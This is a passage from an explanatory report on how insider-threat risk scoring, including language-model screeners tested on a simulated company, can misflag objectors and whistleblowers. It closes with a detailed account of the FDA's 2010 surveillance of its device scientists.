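All five heavily weighted indicators depend on how a manager reads someone's attitude, while absence, which anyone can count, has one of the lowest weights. A gap in the model's scores separated everyone with at least one of these five indicators from the lower-scoring employees with none. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that this gap could serve as a natural threshold for closer monitoring. By their estimates, that threshold would select at least 300 of the 4,000 employees each year, and about 800 if the five behaviours occurred independently.

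To test the model, Greitzer and colleagues asked nine HR professionals and a line manager to rate 24 invented employees. One, Adam, did not get an assignment he badly wanted, stayed angry about it and then broke company rules, "possibly" in defiance of management. His combination of disgruntlement, anger and disregard for authority received the highest average score. The description of Adam mentions no missing data, unusual access or contact with a competitor.

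On average, the ten raters ranked disregard for authority as the most important of the 12 indicators. But they gave an employee who showed only that indicator scores ranging from 14 to 93, on a scale that ended just short of 100. An objector's risk score could therefore depend heavily on who was judging her. The raters disagreed even more about disengagement, which one ranked first and another last.

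The model accounted for about 60% of the variation in the raters' scores, compared with 25% for a simple count of indicators. This shows that software can imitate the judgement of HR staff fairly well, but not that the judgement is right. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge that comparing predictions with real attacks would be a stronger test. They also recommend telling staff about the monitoring, and they intend the results as leads for security officers to follow up. But the leads would come from managers' notes, and the notes about the engineer would be written by the manager whose decision she opposed.

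More recently, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) kept the indicator in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*. They list "a disregard for policies", citing a later paper by Greitzer's team, and resentment towards the organisation among the characteristics of intentional insiders. They also recommend that employers limit indicators to work-related behaviour and leave out personality traits and personal activities. That limit would remove "self-centeredness", another of the 12 indicators, but probably not a refusal to sign off a product, because that is work-related.

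Microsoft scores noncompliance more narrowly. Its template for security policy violations uses alerts from the company's own security software, for example when someone installs malware or turns off a protection on their computer. Microsoft says many employees have permission to install programs and change settings for work, so honest mistakes will trigger some alerts. Still, an indicator for switching off a security feature would not flag the engineer for saying no to her manager.

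Refusal can count against people who hold or want a US security clearance even when no software is involved. *Security Executive Agent Directive 2*, in force since September 2020, covers polygraph (lie-detector) tests. According to the job-board guide *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, refusing the test "without reasonable cause" or failing to cooperate may lead to a further review and possibly an adverse decision. The government's reason is that a spy would have a motive to refuse, but so would an honest person who thinks the test is unreliable or the questions are too personal.

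The words "without reasonable cause" at least require somebody to consider why the person refused, which a risk score does not. According to the same guide, a Defense Department rule also bars officials from taking unfavourable administrative action solely because of a refusal, though they may still deny or temporarily suspend the person's access to certain classified information. Federal agencies' insider-threat hubs combine security records with network data, so a refusal could later appear alongside a record of the person's file activity.

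Forcepoint says its "Clearance Evasion" model covers people who research how to leave facts out of a clearance application or deceive a polygraph. A security office can reasonably worry about such research, but a web search is weak evidence of it, because a nervous applicant who reads about how polygraphs fail may visit many of the same pages.

### What the case studies can support

Greitzer and colleagues drew on several studies of people who had attacked their employers for these indicators. Keeney and colleagues (2005) found that 85% of the insiders had a grievance beforehand, and that in 92% of the sabotage cases the grievance concerned their employment. Randazzo and colleagues (2004) found that in 80% of cases the insider had already drawn official attention for problems such as lateness, arguments and poor work. Shaw and Fischer (2005) looked closely at ten attackers and found that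 nine had been in a serious crisis at work.

Several studies find that many insider attackers had grievances, and managers often knew about the trouble months before the attack. An employer can probably learn something from a colleague's bitter anger. But the studies start with attackers, so they can't show how much more common grievances are among attackers than among everyone else, which an employer needs to know to judge the risk.

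Suppose that 85 of every 100 attackers have a grievance, and so do 40 of every 100 harmless employees. A grievance is then about 2.1 times as common among attackers (85 ÷ 40), a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Learning that someone has a grievance therefore roughly doubles the odds that they are an attacker. If 85 of every 100 harmless employees also have a grievance, the ratio is 1 and the indicator doesn't help distinguish them from attackers, even though 85 of every 100 attackers still have one.

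HR staff at the Pacific Northwest laboratory estimated that only 2.5% of employees are disgruntled in a given year. The 85% figure for attackers was measured differently, so the resulting ratio of 34 doesn't show that disgruntlement is an excellent indicator. The 85% includes any grievance that came to light once people knew there had been an attack, and a grievance is easy to find in most careers if one looks for it. The 2.5% includes only disgruntlement severe enough for a manager to record. A fair comparison would measure attackers and harmless colleagues in the same way, before anyone knew which were which. Greitzer and colleagues themselves cite earlier researchers who warned that valid data on good employees were lacking, and that good and bad employees may have many characteristics in common.

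Little research has filled that gap. Ruohonen and Saddiqa found that work in the field generally lacked validation and replication, and their search found no relevant papers in psychology journals. They concluded that it was impossible to say whether technical methods work better than psychological ones, or whether employers need psychological profiling at all.

Even a good comparison with ordinary staff would not help the engineer much, because whistleblowers, almost by definition, think the organisation has done something wrong. If 85% of attackers have a grievance and nearly all whistleblowers do, a grievance is slightly better evidence that someone is a whistleblower than that they are an attacker. An indicator that distinguishes attackers from ordinary staff could therefore still fail to distinguish them from whistleblowers.

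The relevant signals also depend on what kind of attack the employer fears. Greitzer and colleagues cite Shropshire's (2009) study of 62 deliberate security breaches, which linked espionage to changes in a person's finances, and sabotage to strained relationships, substance abuse and job changes. A single score that adds up signs of both will hide this difference. Anger is more plausible as a warning of sabotage than of theft for money, and Verizon found money to be a far more common motive than a grudge.

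Shaw and Fischer thought that timely help with the person's anger or distress could have prevented most of the attacks in their ten cases, and that clumsy management had made many of the cases worse. Greitzer and colleagues likewise hoped that early warning would benefit the employee, for instance through a move to a more suitable job. If the engineer's anger prompted her manager to ask about the pump, the same indicator might lead to a repair.

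### A thief and a whistleblower

These indicators can put a whistleblower ahead of a thief on an analyst's list. In an invented example, an employer scores staff with a weighted sum of five signals. One employee is a thief who copies a great many files but is cheerful and sociable. Another is a whistleblower who copies only the few documents she needs to prove her case, but she also works late, complains about what she has found, sees less of her colleagues and uses private tools to talk to a lawyer.

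| Signal | Weight | Thief's signal | Whistleblower's signal | Added to thief's score | Added to whistleblower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data movement | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.090 |
| Off-hours activity | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.160 |
| Reduced contact | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| Privacy tools | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.120 |
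| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.450 | 0.595 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the whistleblower triggers an alert and the thief does not. If the employer used only data movement and off-hours activity, the order would reverse, with the thief scoring 0.37 and the whistleblower 0.21. Both scores would be lower because dropping the other signals removes half of the total weight, so the employer would have to lower the threshold to match.

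If the weights keep their proportions within each group, the whistleblower ranks first whenever sentiment, contact and privacy together make up more than about 34% of the total weight. They make up half in this example. Data movement doesn't decide who ranks first here, even though it has the largest single weight.

In one respect the example makes the indicators look worse than it should, because it assumes the thief is contented. If he had the whistleblower's values for sentiment and contact, his score would rise to 0.68, which is the highest score and well over the threshold. The whistleblower would still trigger an alert at 0.595. The thief would also outrank her without those two signals, because he already scores higher on data movement and off-hours activity alone.

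The extra signals are more useful before an insider has acted. A saboteur who has not yet touched a system has moved no data, so anger and withdrawal may be the only warning, but a whistleblower who has not yet collected evidence may show exactly the same signs.

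## How often are the flags wrong?

An employer could tolerate many wrong flags if most of the people its system flagged were real threats. The proportion who are real threats depends on the base rate, the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of real threats that the system flags. Vendors and researchers sometimes publish the last two. The base rate is much harder to find, and it can matter more than either.

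### From error rates to people

If 10 of an employer's 10,000 staff are real threats, the base rate is 0.1%. A system that flags 85% of real threats and 17% of harmless people will flag, on average, 8.5 of the 10 threats and about 1,700 of the other 9,990 people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real threats, is about 0.5%, so it flags roughly 200 harmless people for each real threat.

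With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

There are so many more harmless people than threats that even a small share of them can outnumber all the threats. A much better system, which flags all 10 threats and only 2.1% of the roughly 10,000 harmless people, would still flag about 210 harmless people, so only about 4.5% of the people it flagged would be real threats. To raise that to half, it would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless people while still catching all 10 threats.

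Both pairs of error rates come from studies published since 2025, but the figure of 10 threats is an assumption. The weaker system's precision would be about 4.8% if 100 of the 10,000 staff were threats, and about 0.05% if only one were.

US government agencies faced this problem with lie detectors long before they had behaviour analytics. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar calculation for 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. The Council, which advises the government on science, assumed a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supported. The table shows its results alongside the two examples above.

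| Test | Real threats flagged, out of 10 | Harmless people flagged, out of 9,990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with 85% detection and 17% false positives | 8.5 | about 1,700 | 0.5% |
| Software with 100% detection and 2.1% false positives | 10 | about 210 | 4.5% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

On the last setting, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% of them correctly. So when threats are this rare, a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy means very little.

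The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening gave the US Department of Energy an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. A failed test could still have some value. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, though they seldom do so for very rare conditions, and they usually have a more accurate test for those who screen positive. The Council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised agencies that used the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate in detail, not as grounds for action against the employee.

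An analyst can follow up on an insider-risk system's flag by looking at what the person did. If the analyst clears 95% of the harmless people on the first list and keeps 90% of the threats, about 85 harmless people and seven or eight threats would remain. Precision would be about 8%, a large improvement on the first list, but most of the people the analyst escalated would still be harmless. Automatic access restrictions take effect without this check.

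A false-positive rate also means little without a time period. If a system wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless staff each week, about 41% of all harmless staff would get at least one flag within a year. In practice, the same people would probably get flags repeatedly, since someone who works odd hours tends to work them every week. The flags would then be spread over fewer people, some of whom would get many.

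### One vendor's own test

The 85% and 17% figures come from *AI-Driven IRM* (2025), in which Koli, Kalra and colleagues compared two ways of scoring risk for a product of Vectoredge, the security company they work for. The older method adds up points under fixed rules. The newer one uses a neural network that learns what ordinary activity looks like and scores departures from it.

| Measure | Fixed rules | Neural network |
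|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 42% | 17% |
| Detection rate | 65% | 85% |
| Miss rate | 18% | 12% |

Every real threat is either detected or missed, so the last two rows should add up to 100% in each column, but they add up to 83% and 97%. At least one number in each column must be wrong or mislabeled. The 42% is also doubtful, because one table in the paper lists it as the rate for the fixed rules and another as the rate for the neural network before any feedback.

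Koli and colleagues also don't state whether the rates count people, sessions or single actions. Security staff often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless. If they meant that, their system's precision would be 83%, and the calculation for 10,000 staff would not apply. The safest conclusion is that the neural network raised fewer false alarms than the fixed rules in the company's own test. The 17% figure is useful as an illustration, but not as a measurement of what employers should expect.

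A worked example in the paper shows how fixed rules could produce a high rate of wrong flags. An employee with few access rights moves five files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and each move adds 4 points. The employee is working outside office hours, from an unfamiliar internet address and on a device that doesn't meet company rules, and each of these adds 5 points. The system multiplies the total of 35 by 1.1 because the employee is junior, giving 38.5 out of 100. Alerts typically start at 30, so moving these files would lead to an investigation.

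By the same arithmetic, a junior employee who moved seven files in the middle of the day on an approved laptop would score 30.8, which is also enough for an alert. An administrator with wide access who did the same things as the employee in the example could score as little as 17.5, because the rules multiply administrators' scores by between 0.5 and 0.9. That may spare administrators from alerts about routine work, but it also means that a larger share of the wrong flags falls on junior staff, who can usually do less damage.

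The neural network's improvement partly reflects its agreement with the people who trained it. Analysts changed 12% of its scores during a 60-day trial, and the company retrained it on their corrections. The company's experts and an administrator had also labelled the test data. This is sensible if the analysts are usually right, but if they counted the pump engineer's letter as a leak, her case would not appear in the false-positive rate.

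### Ten language models and a simulated company

Flynt could measure errors more cleanly with the OrgForge-IT benchmark because it simulates a company, so it is certain who did what. A program decides every event over 51 days, and language models write only the text of messages and documents. Three employees are threats. Jordan is negligent and pastes a secret credential, such as a password, into a description of some code. Tasha is disgruntled. Jax is malicious and, among other things, gathers files over several days and moves them out of the company. Of the 2,904 records in the test, 106 show one of the three doing something suspicious.

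Each of ten language models first read records from before anyone misbehaved, so any flag was wrong. It then read the later records a week at a time and escalated people who showed at least two suspicious signals. Finally, it received the full activity record and chat history of each person it had escalated, and classified them as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat.

The main scores cover only Tasha and Jax. Jordan made one mistake in one place, so the two-signal rule excludes Jordan, and a separate scanner looks for exposed credentials. All ten models flagged both Tasha and Jax, so each model's 100% detection rate is based on two people.

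| Model | False-positive rate on clean data | Harmless people escalated later | Final verdict on the scam victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1% (1 of 48) | 1 | Innocent |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% (1 of 48) | 1 | Suspicious or likely threat |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.3% | 1 | Suspicious or likely threat |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.3% (3 of 48) | 3 | Suspicious or likely threat |
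| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3% (39 of 48) | 39 | Suspicious or likely threat |

These models had the same detection rate, but the worst wrongly flagged 39 times as many people as the best. An employer who compared only detection rates would miss this difference. Flynt argues that nobody should report a detection score without the false-positive rate.

Even the best result is uncertain, because 48 people is a small group. One wrong flag among 48 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 11% (95% confidence interval). In a workforce of 10,000, that would mean between five and 1,100 people wrongly flagged. Flynt also used only one simulated company, and acknowledges that the models might rank differently in another.

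The third job was a safeguard. After reading the records of the 39 harmless people it had escalated, Llama 3.3 cleared 38 of them. An employer who looked only at the final verdicts would think the system was fairly careful and miss that it had gone through the chat histories of 38 people who had done nothing wrong.

The one person it did not clear was Chris, whose account Jax took over after a phone call. Seven other models also judged Chris suspicious or a likely threat. The evidence in Chris's favour was good. The intruder used an unfamiliar kind of computer and a different login method, while Chris kept working normally that day from a known device. Devstral and Opus concluded that the strange session was someone else's.

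Several of the other models had identified the same facts. Sonnet wrote that all of Chris's other logins that day came from his known device on the company's network, but still called him suspicious. DeepSeek labelled him a victim of social engineering (being tricked into handing over access) and also called him suspicious. So having a language model read the pump engineer's letter to the regulator might not protect her. The model might correctly report that she had written about patient safety and still leave her marked as a risk.

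More capable models may make this mistake less often. Opus cleared Chris, while Sonnet and Haiku, the smaller models from the same developer, did not. All ten models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But an employer who screens thousands of people has a reason to choose a cheaper model, so staff may not be screened by the best one available.

### Who counts as a threat

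Tasha's case raises a harder problem than Chris's, because the benchmark counts flagging her as correct. From day 10, the simulation adds passive-aggressive remarks to her chat messages. She also reads other departments' work tickets and logs in between 6 and 7 a.m. or between 7 and 9 p.m., from the office network and on her usual device. She takes no data. All ten models rated her suspicious or a likely threat.

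The models did not need the tickets, which are the closest thing to misconduct in her record. In Flynt's breakdown of the evidence, models earned credit for citing her tone and her hours, but none earned credit for citing the tickets.

The scoring would punish a model that gave Tasha the benefit of the doubt. Flynt combines precision and the detection rate into a single measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

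A model that flags Jax, Tasha and Chris has a precision of two thirds and a detection rate of 1, so its F1 is 0.80. Eight of the ten models got this score. A model that flagged only Jax, clearing Tasha, the scam victim, and Chris, the unhappy employee, would have a precision of 1 and a detection rate of one half, for an F1 of 0.67. A developer who tuned a product to this benchmark would therefore score higher by flagging all three, including Chris, than by flagging only Jax.

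Flynt's label is a defensible prediction, since an employee who grows bitter and starts reading other departments' work might go on to steal something. But the simulation ends without showing whether the prediction would have come true. The engineer, who argued with her manager and opened test reports from other projects, could easily get the same label.

Another benchmark study treats people like Tasha the opposite way. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection*, the University of Illinois Chicago paper that sorts staff into four types, counts only the malicious type as a threat, so an intervention against a disgruntled employee is a false positive. Flagging the same person could therefore raise a system's score in one 2026 study and lower it in the other. A buyer comparing the two false-positive rates would not know this without reading how each study defined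 a threat.

### Why simulated staff are easier to judge

Much of the research on detection uses the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created. It contains invented logins, emails, file activity and web use for the staff of an imaginary organisation. Vectoredge's researchers and the Illinois team both used it. The dataset has been a great help to researchers because real companies rarely share such records and invented ones don't expose anyone's private information.

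It also makes detectors look better than they are likely to be in a real workplace. A simulation contains only the innocent unusual behaviour its designers thought to include. Real employees cover for sick colleagues, prepare for lawsuits, move house and quarrel with their managers, any of which can change their pattern of activity. If few simulated employees behave unusually for innocent reasons, unusual behaviour is a much more reliable sign of guilt in the simulation than in a real office. Flynt also criticises CERT because its range of behaviour is limited and nobody can generate new versions of it with different organisations or threats. Researchers who keep using the same fixed data may develop methods that work better on that data than elsewhere.

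ChimeraLog is a newer dataset in which language models play the staff of technology, finance and medical organisations and carry out 15 types of insider attack. Flynt reports that existing detection methods had an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog. The drop shows how much a score can depend on who designed the simulation. Like CERT, ChimeraLog is synthetic, so 0.83 is not an estimate of performance in a real company.

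Even results on CERT are hard to compare with one another, because the dataset's versions differ and a study can score people, days or single log entries. Flynt describes an F1 of about 0.89 as the strongest known result on version 6.2, but the average on CERT in the other comparison was 0.99.

An F1 score also depends on how common threats are in the test. In the workforce of 10,000 with 10 threats, a detector with a precision and a detection rate of 0.99, and so an F1 of 0.99, would wrongly flag only about one in every 100,000 harmless people. A detector with the same F1 in a test with many attackers might wrongly flag a much larger share.

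The Illinois paper used a more realistic base rate, five malicious users among 4,000, and tested whether a system could catch them before any data left. At its most sensitive reported setting, the researchers' own method caught 28.3% of malicious users in time and intervened against 1.54% of the other users. That is about 62 harmless people for an average of 1.4 insiders caught in time, or more than 40 to one. At a much stricter setting, the method lost most of its ability to catch insiders early.

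Rival methods did worse, and the results for one suggest that a method can do well on one test and fail almost completely on another. It was a transformer, a type of neural network, that processes each person's activity in sequence. According to Flynt, the approach's developers had reported 96.61% accuracy on CERT data, but in the Illinois test it missed every malicious user in one set of runs and 95% in another. The Illinois researchers trained it themselves and tested it on behaviour generated by their own model, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

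The researchers also simulated a change in how harmless staff behave, such as might follow a merger or a move to new computer systems. False positives rose, and they rose more the earlier the change came. The researchers suggest refitting the model after such events, which employers can usually anticipate. Until that is done, the system will compare people's behavior with what was normal before the change.

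### What real email shows

In *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) studied 994 real emails picked at random from the archive of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. With funding from the US Department of Defense, they designed one scale for negative feeling and another for signs of insider risk. Three trained raters applied both scales.

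About 22% of the emails, or 222, contained some negative feeling. Only 36 of those, about 16%, showed signs of insider risk. Every email with a sign of risk was negative, so a search for negative emails would have found all 36, along with 186 others. Shaw and colleagues warned that relying on negative feeling alone would produce a very high built-in false-positive rate. Limiting the search to moderately or strongly negative emails would have cut the list to 15, eight of which showed signs of risk, but it would have missed the other 28 emails that did.

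Those figures still overstate the method's accuracy, because an email can contain a sign of risk without its writer being a threat. The risk scale's "concerning behaviors" include refusing a supervisor's instructions, going over a supervisor's head and, in some settings, filing complaints, all of which an objector or a whistleblower can do.

Shaw and colleagues then compared groups of writers, including ten people who had gone on to attack their organisations.

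| Writers | Average insider-risk score |
|---|---|
| Random Enron emails | 0.07 |
| Ten people who later committed insider attacks | 17.93 |
| People discussing depression in online chat rooms | 25.70 |
| Thirteen Enron employees who complained, with no known insider attack | 26.79 |
| A banker's public article criticising his firm's ethics | 46 |

The researchers set out to test whether the scale could separate all of these groups from ordinary office email, and it did. It did not separate attackers from complainers. The complainers scored higher on average, but scores varied so widely within both small groups that the difference could easily be chance.

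The banker was Greg Smith, who resigned from Goldman Sachs in 2012 and published his reasons in a newspaper article. His score is probably inflated, because an article gives raters more to count than a short email does, and the researchers seem to have adjusted for length only when they tracked one stalker's emails over time. They also looked for complainers by scanning email subject lines, which would tend to turn up the most vocal ones. The comparison is still unusually relevant because it includes people who objected and did no known harm.

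Shaw and colleagues cite work suggesting that outspoken people might be poor suspects. In it, the threat-assessment specialists Calhoun and Weston (2008) distinguish "howlers", who voice grievances and even threats, from "hunters", who plan an attack without announcing it. Howlers may be much less likely to attack. If that holds for insiders, a system that scores people on angry language will tend to flag the less dangerous group.

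A later test is described in *Sentiment Analysis Research*, an undated summary from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Behavioural scientists and insider-threat specialists hand-coded 22,644 email threads from 1,086 people, then ran five text-analysis tools on the same messages. According to the summary, all five had lower precision and detection rates than insider-threat programmes need, though it does not give the figures. MITRE adds that mature programmes are not interested in general disgruntlement because it is not specific enough.

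Today's language models can interpret an email far better than older sentiment tools, so they would probably agree with MITRE's coders more often. But MITRE also says that nobody had a set of messages from known threats to test against, and better models would not solve that problem. Even a tool that always agreed with an expert about an email could be wrong about the person who wrote it, because the expert could be wrong.

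Ruohonen and Saddiqa found the same gap in their review of research on insider psychology. There are no easily available public datasets of insiders caught by employers or law-enforcement agencies. They advise organisations to use psychology to motivate staff instead of profiling them, which involves doubtful methods and "potentially dangerous false positives".

An employer's own alert records would help, but they would not be enough to establish how often the flags are wrong. Nobody knows how many threats the system missed, and an analyst may close an alert because it looks uninteresting, not because the person is innocent. An investigation can also affect the result, because someone who looks hard enough at a flagged employee's files may find a broken rule, and the flag is then recorded as correct. The National Research Council found similar faults in field studies of the polygraph. Many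 had no independent way to establish the truth, and some included cases whose outcome the test had affected. The Council concluded that such studies probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy.

### Whistleblowers inside the average

None of these studies gives a false-positive rate for whistleblowers. The closest substitute is Shaw's data on complainers, but it covers 13 people from one company, and raters scored their emails by hand. To measure the rate properly, an employer would have to check how its system scored people who later turned out to have made protected disclosures.

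Whistleblowers are so few that a system can flag most of them and still have a low overall false-positive rate. The better of the two systems flags all 10 threats among 10,000 staff and 2.1% of the harmless people. Suppose 20 of the harmless people are preparing to report wrongdoing, and the system flags 60% of them because they are angry, secretive and copying documents. Both of these numbers are invented, but the indicators make a high rate plausible. The system would flag 12 whistleblowers and 10 real threats, but its false-positive rate for all harmless staff would rise only from 2.1% to 2.2%.

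## What happened when US government monitoring met whistleblowers and dissenters?

In the United States, the pump engineer would send her letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In April 2010 the FDA began secretly recording the screen of one of its own scientists, Robert Smith, who had complained to Congress that the agency was approving unsafe devices. It later monitored four of his colleagues too. An inspector general, two congressional committees and a federal court examined the case, so there is an unusual amount of evidence about what the software collected and who decided to use it.

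### How the FDA chose its targets

Smith worked at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, the part of the FDA that reviews medical devices before they go on sale. In 2007, scientists there began objecting that managers were letting through cancer-detection devices without enough testing. According to the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), the scientists took their complaints to Congress, to President-elect Obama's transition team and to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

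During the same period, newspapers published details from the Center's confidential files. Manufacturers hand over trade secrets when they apply for approval, and an FDA employee who reveals them to the press may be committing a crime. Managers therefore had a real leak to investigate, but the people they suspected had also made legally protected complaints.

The monitoring followed a *New York Times* article of 28 March 2010, which described a dispute over a General Electric scanner for colon cancer and quoted Smith. General Electric's lawyers complained to the FDA in a letter dated 16 April. The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Office of Inspector General later investigated. According to its *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), the letter reached the Center's executive officer, Ruth McKee,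 on 21 April. A contractor installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop the next day, and managers do not seem to have considered any other response.

No software had given Smith a risk score. Managers picked him partly because the article quoted him, and his supervisors also suspected him of ghostwriting other reviewers' reports. An audit after a leak in 2009 had identified him as the only person who opened the leaked files without a valid reason. The House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee report that the Center forwarded four names from that audit, so someone had presumably decided that the other three had valid reasons to open the files.

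It is less clear who decided to monitor him. Jeffrey Shuren, the Center's director, told the committees that the chief information officer, Lori Davis, had authorised it. Davis remembered that McKee had asked whether her office could do it and that she had said yes. "So in my mind that was the authorization to proceed," she said. She knew of no written authorisation. The FDA had no policy on monitoring its staff, and the contractors who did the work received no legal guidance.

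### What the software recorded

The FDA used Spector, which logged each keystroke, including passwords, and took a picture of the screen every few seconds. At the five-second interval the committees give, that is 5,760 images in an eight-hour day. The FDA also used EnCase, which copied the contents of a computer's drive and of any personal memory stick plugged into it.

McKee gave the contractors a single page of search terms: "colonography", the letter K followed by a string of numbers (the FDA's label for a type of device application), and the names of six employees for whom Smith might have ghostwritten. Spector could not limit its recording to these subjects, so it captured everything on the screen. The contractors then looked through tens of thousands of images for anything relevant.

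The images included Smith's private email, because he had opened it on an FDA computer. They also included messages to Congress, draft whistleblower complaints and correspondence with lawyers. The scientists later alleged in court that Smith, a doctor and lawyer, had been advising several colleagues on a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel since early 2010. If so, searching his screen for colleagues' names was quite likely to turn up legal advice. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone at the FDA had read the keystroke logs or used the passwords to enter private accounts.

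In June 2010 a contractor summarised two weeks of images in an interim report that sorted people into categories. "Primary" subjects were FDA insiders who communicated most often about ghostwriting or releasing confidential information. "Ancillary" subjects were people outside the agency, including a member of Congress and congressional staff. The contractor was in effect ranking people by how much they talked to one another about the disputed devices, and colleagues preparing a joint complaint would talk about them constantly.

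The inspector general withheld the scientists' names, but the committees identified Smith as the first person monitored. Managers chose the next four targets partly from his email contacts.

| Scientist | Monitoring began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Smith) | 22 April 2010 | Leave from 7 July 2010; appointment expired on 31 July |
| 2 | 24 May 2010 | Off duty with pay from May 2011; termination in October 2011 |
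| 3 | 30 June 2010 | No renewal of appointment in November 2010 |
| 4 | 30 June 2010 | Notice of removal in December 2010; temporary reappointment from February 2012 to September 2013 |
| 5 | 30 June 2010 | Still working at the Center in February 2014 |

The monitoring did produce some evidence of leaks. In the spring of 2011, the Center apologised to several companies because an employee had emailed their confidential information to outsiders in July or August 2010. But those emails came months after the article that had prompted the investigation. According to the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, the FDA never found out who had given documents to the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*.

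Shuren took a more permissive view of leaks than the investigation might suggest. When a colleague told him that information was leaving the agency, he replied that he understood staff could share confidential commercial information with the press if they believed the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger to public health.

In May 2012 the surveillance records became public by accident. An HHS contractor, hired to turn them into printable files, put about 80,000 pages on an open website for six days. Anyone could search and read the scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers, along with confidential FDA documents of the kind the agency had been trying to protect. HHS officials had ticked boxes on the order form stating that the files held no personal or sensitive information. The department later called this a clerical error.

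### What the investigators and the court decided

The two official accounts agree that the FDA should have taken legal advice before it started monitoring, but they draw different conclusions about the monitoring itself. The HHS Office of Inspector General judged the Center's concern about leaks reasonable and noted that a log-on message told all staff they had no right to privacy on the network. It found no evidence that the FDA had set out to capture messages to Congress, and it left the question of legality to the courts. The committees concluded that the surveillance was unlawful to the extent that it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel.

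Both could be right about the facts, because software that records everything will record protected messages whether or not anybody is looking for them. In June 2012, the Office of Special Counsel warned agencies against monitoring "specifically designed to target" disclosures to that office or to inspectors general. If the inspector general was right about the FDA's intentions, that warning didn't cover the FDA's monitoring, even though the monitoring caught the kind of message the guidance was meant to protect. Carolyn Lerner, who headed the office, had taken a broader view that February. RAPS (2012), a publication for regulatory professionals, reported that she thought the FDA's activities could dissuade employees from making important disclosures.

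Both accounts came from interested parties. Staff of a Republican representative and a Republican senator wrote the committees' report. AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) describes Democrats citing the inspector general to defend the surveillance at a hearing. The inspector general's office had also been involved in the events, because FDA officials had been asking it to investigate the leaks since 2009. In May 2010 it turned down one of these requests for lack of evidence of a crime, and noted that whistleblower law might apply. The office opened a case after the Center asked again in June, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

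The committees also asked why an agency investigating a past leak would record what its staff did next. The contractors answered that people usually leak through personal webmail, which leaves so few traces on a work computer that old messages generally can't be recovered. They may well have been right, but that meant the software could catch the original leaker only if that person leaked again, and in the meantime it would record everything else the scientists wrote.

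The committees took no position on whether the scientists were right about the devices. The law can protect a good-faith report even if it turns out to be mistaken. Canterbury, testifying for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that the scientists reasonably believed the approval process was broken. The group had its own stake, since the contractors' interim report listed its emails with Smith.

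In *Hardy v. Hamburg*, six current and former FDA scientists sued, alleging that the agency had selected people for surveillance because they had criticised it, and that it had sent one of them a warning letter for failing to report private emails that other people had sent her. Judge Reggie Walton of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the allegations were troubling if true. He dismissed the case in September 2014 without deciding whether the FDA had retaliated, because federal employees must generally take retaliation claims to the Office of Special Counsel first, and its review was still under way. *Judge Dismisses FDA Spying Case But Not Because It's Innocent*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes Walton as finding that the scientists had "alleged no shortage of facts".

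Under an interim policy the FDA issued in September 2013, only three of its most senior officials can now authorise monitoring. They must do so in writing after consulting lawyers, and the monitoring must be no wider than its purpose requires. The inspector general considered this an adequate response to its recommendations, but the committees disagreed because officials could still read protected messages that the software happened to capture.

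### From named suspects to every user

The FDA had stopped monitoring the last of the scientists by 9 October 2011. Two days earlier, President Obama had signed the order creating the federal Insider Threat Program. The FDA had installed Spector on the computers of five people it already suspected, whereas the new programme would cover everyone who used a classified network.

According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's 2017 guide, monitoring software on classified networks must be able to log keystrokes, capture the screen, copy files and record the full content of emails and chats.

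Under this arrangement, analysts often make the first selection of targets using "triggers", rules they write to raise an alert when someone's activity meets certain conditions. The guide recommends that only a few people know the details, and that they keep them even from the agency's IT staff. This secrecy makes sense because system administrators have wide access and are among the people the programme most needs to watch. It also means that employees cannot check whether a trigger covers, say, an email to a journalist. Lawyers review the triggers, and several agencies have supervisors or outsiders check what the analysts look at.

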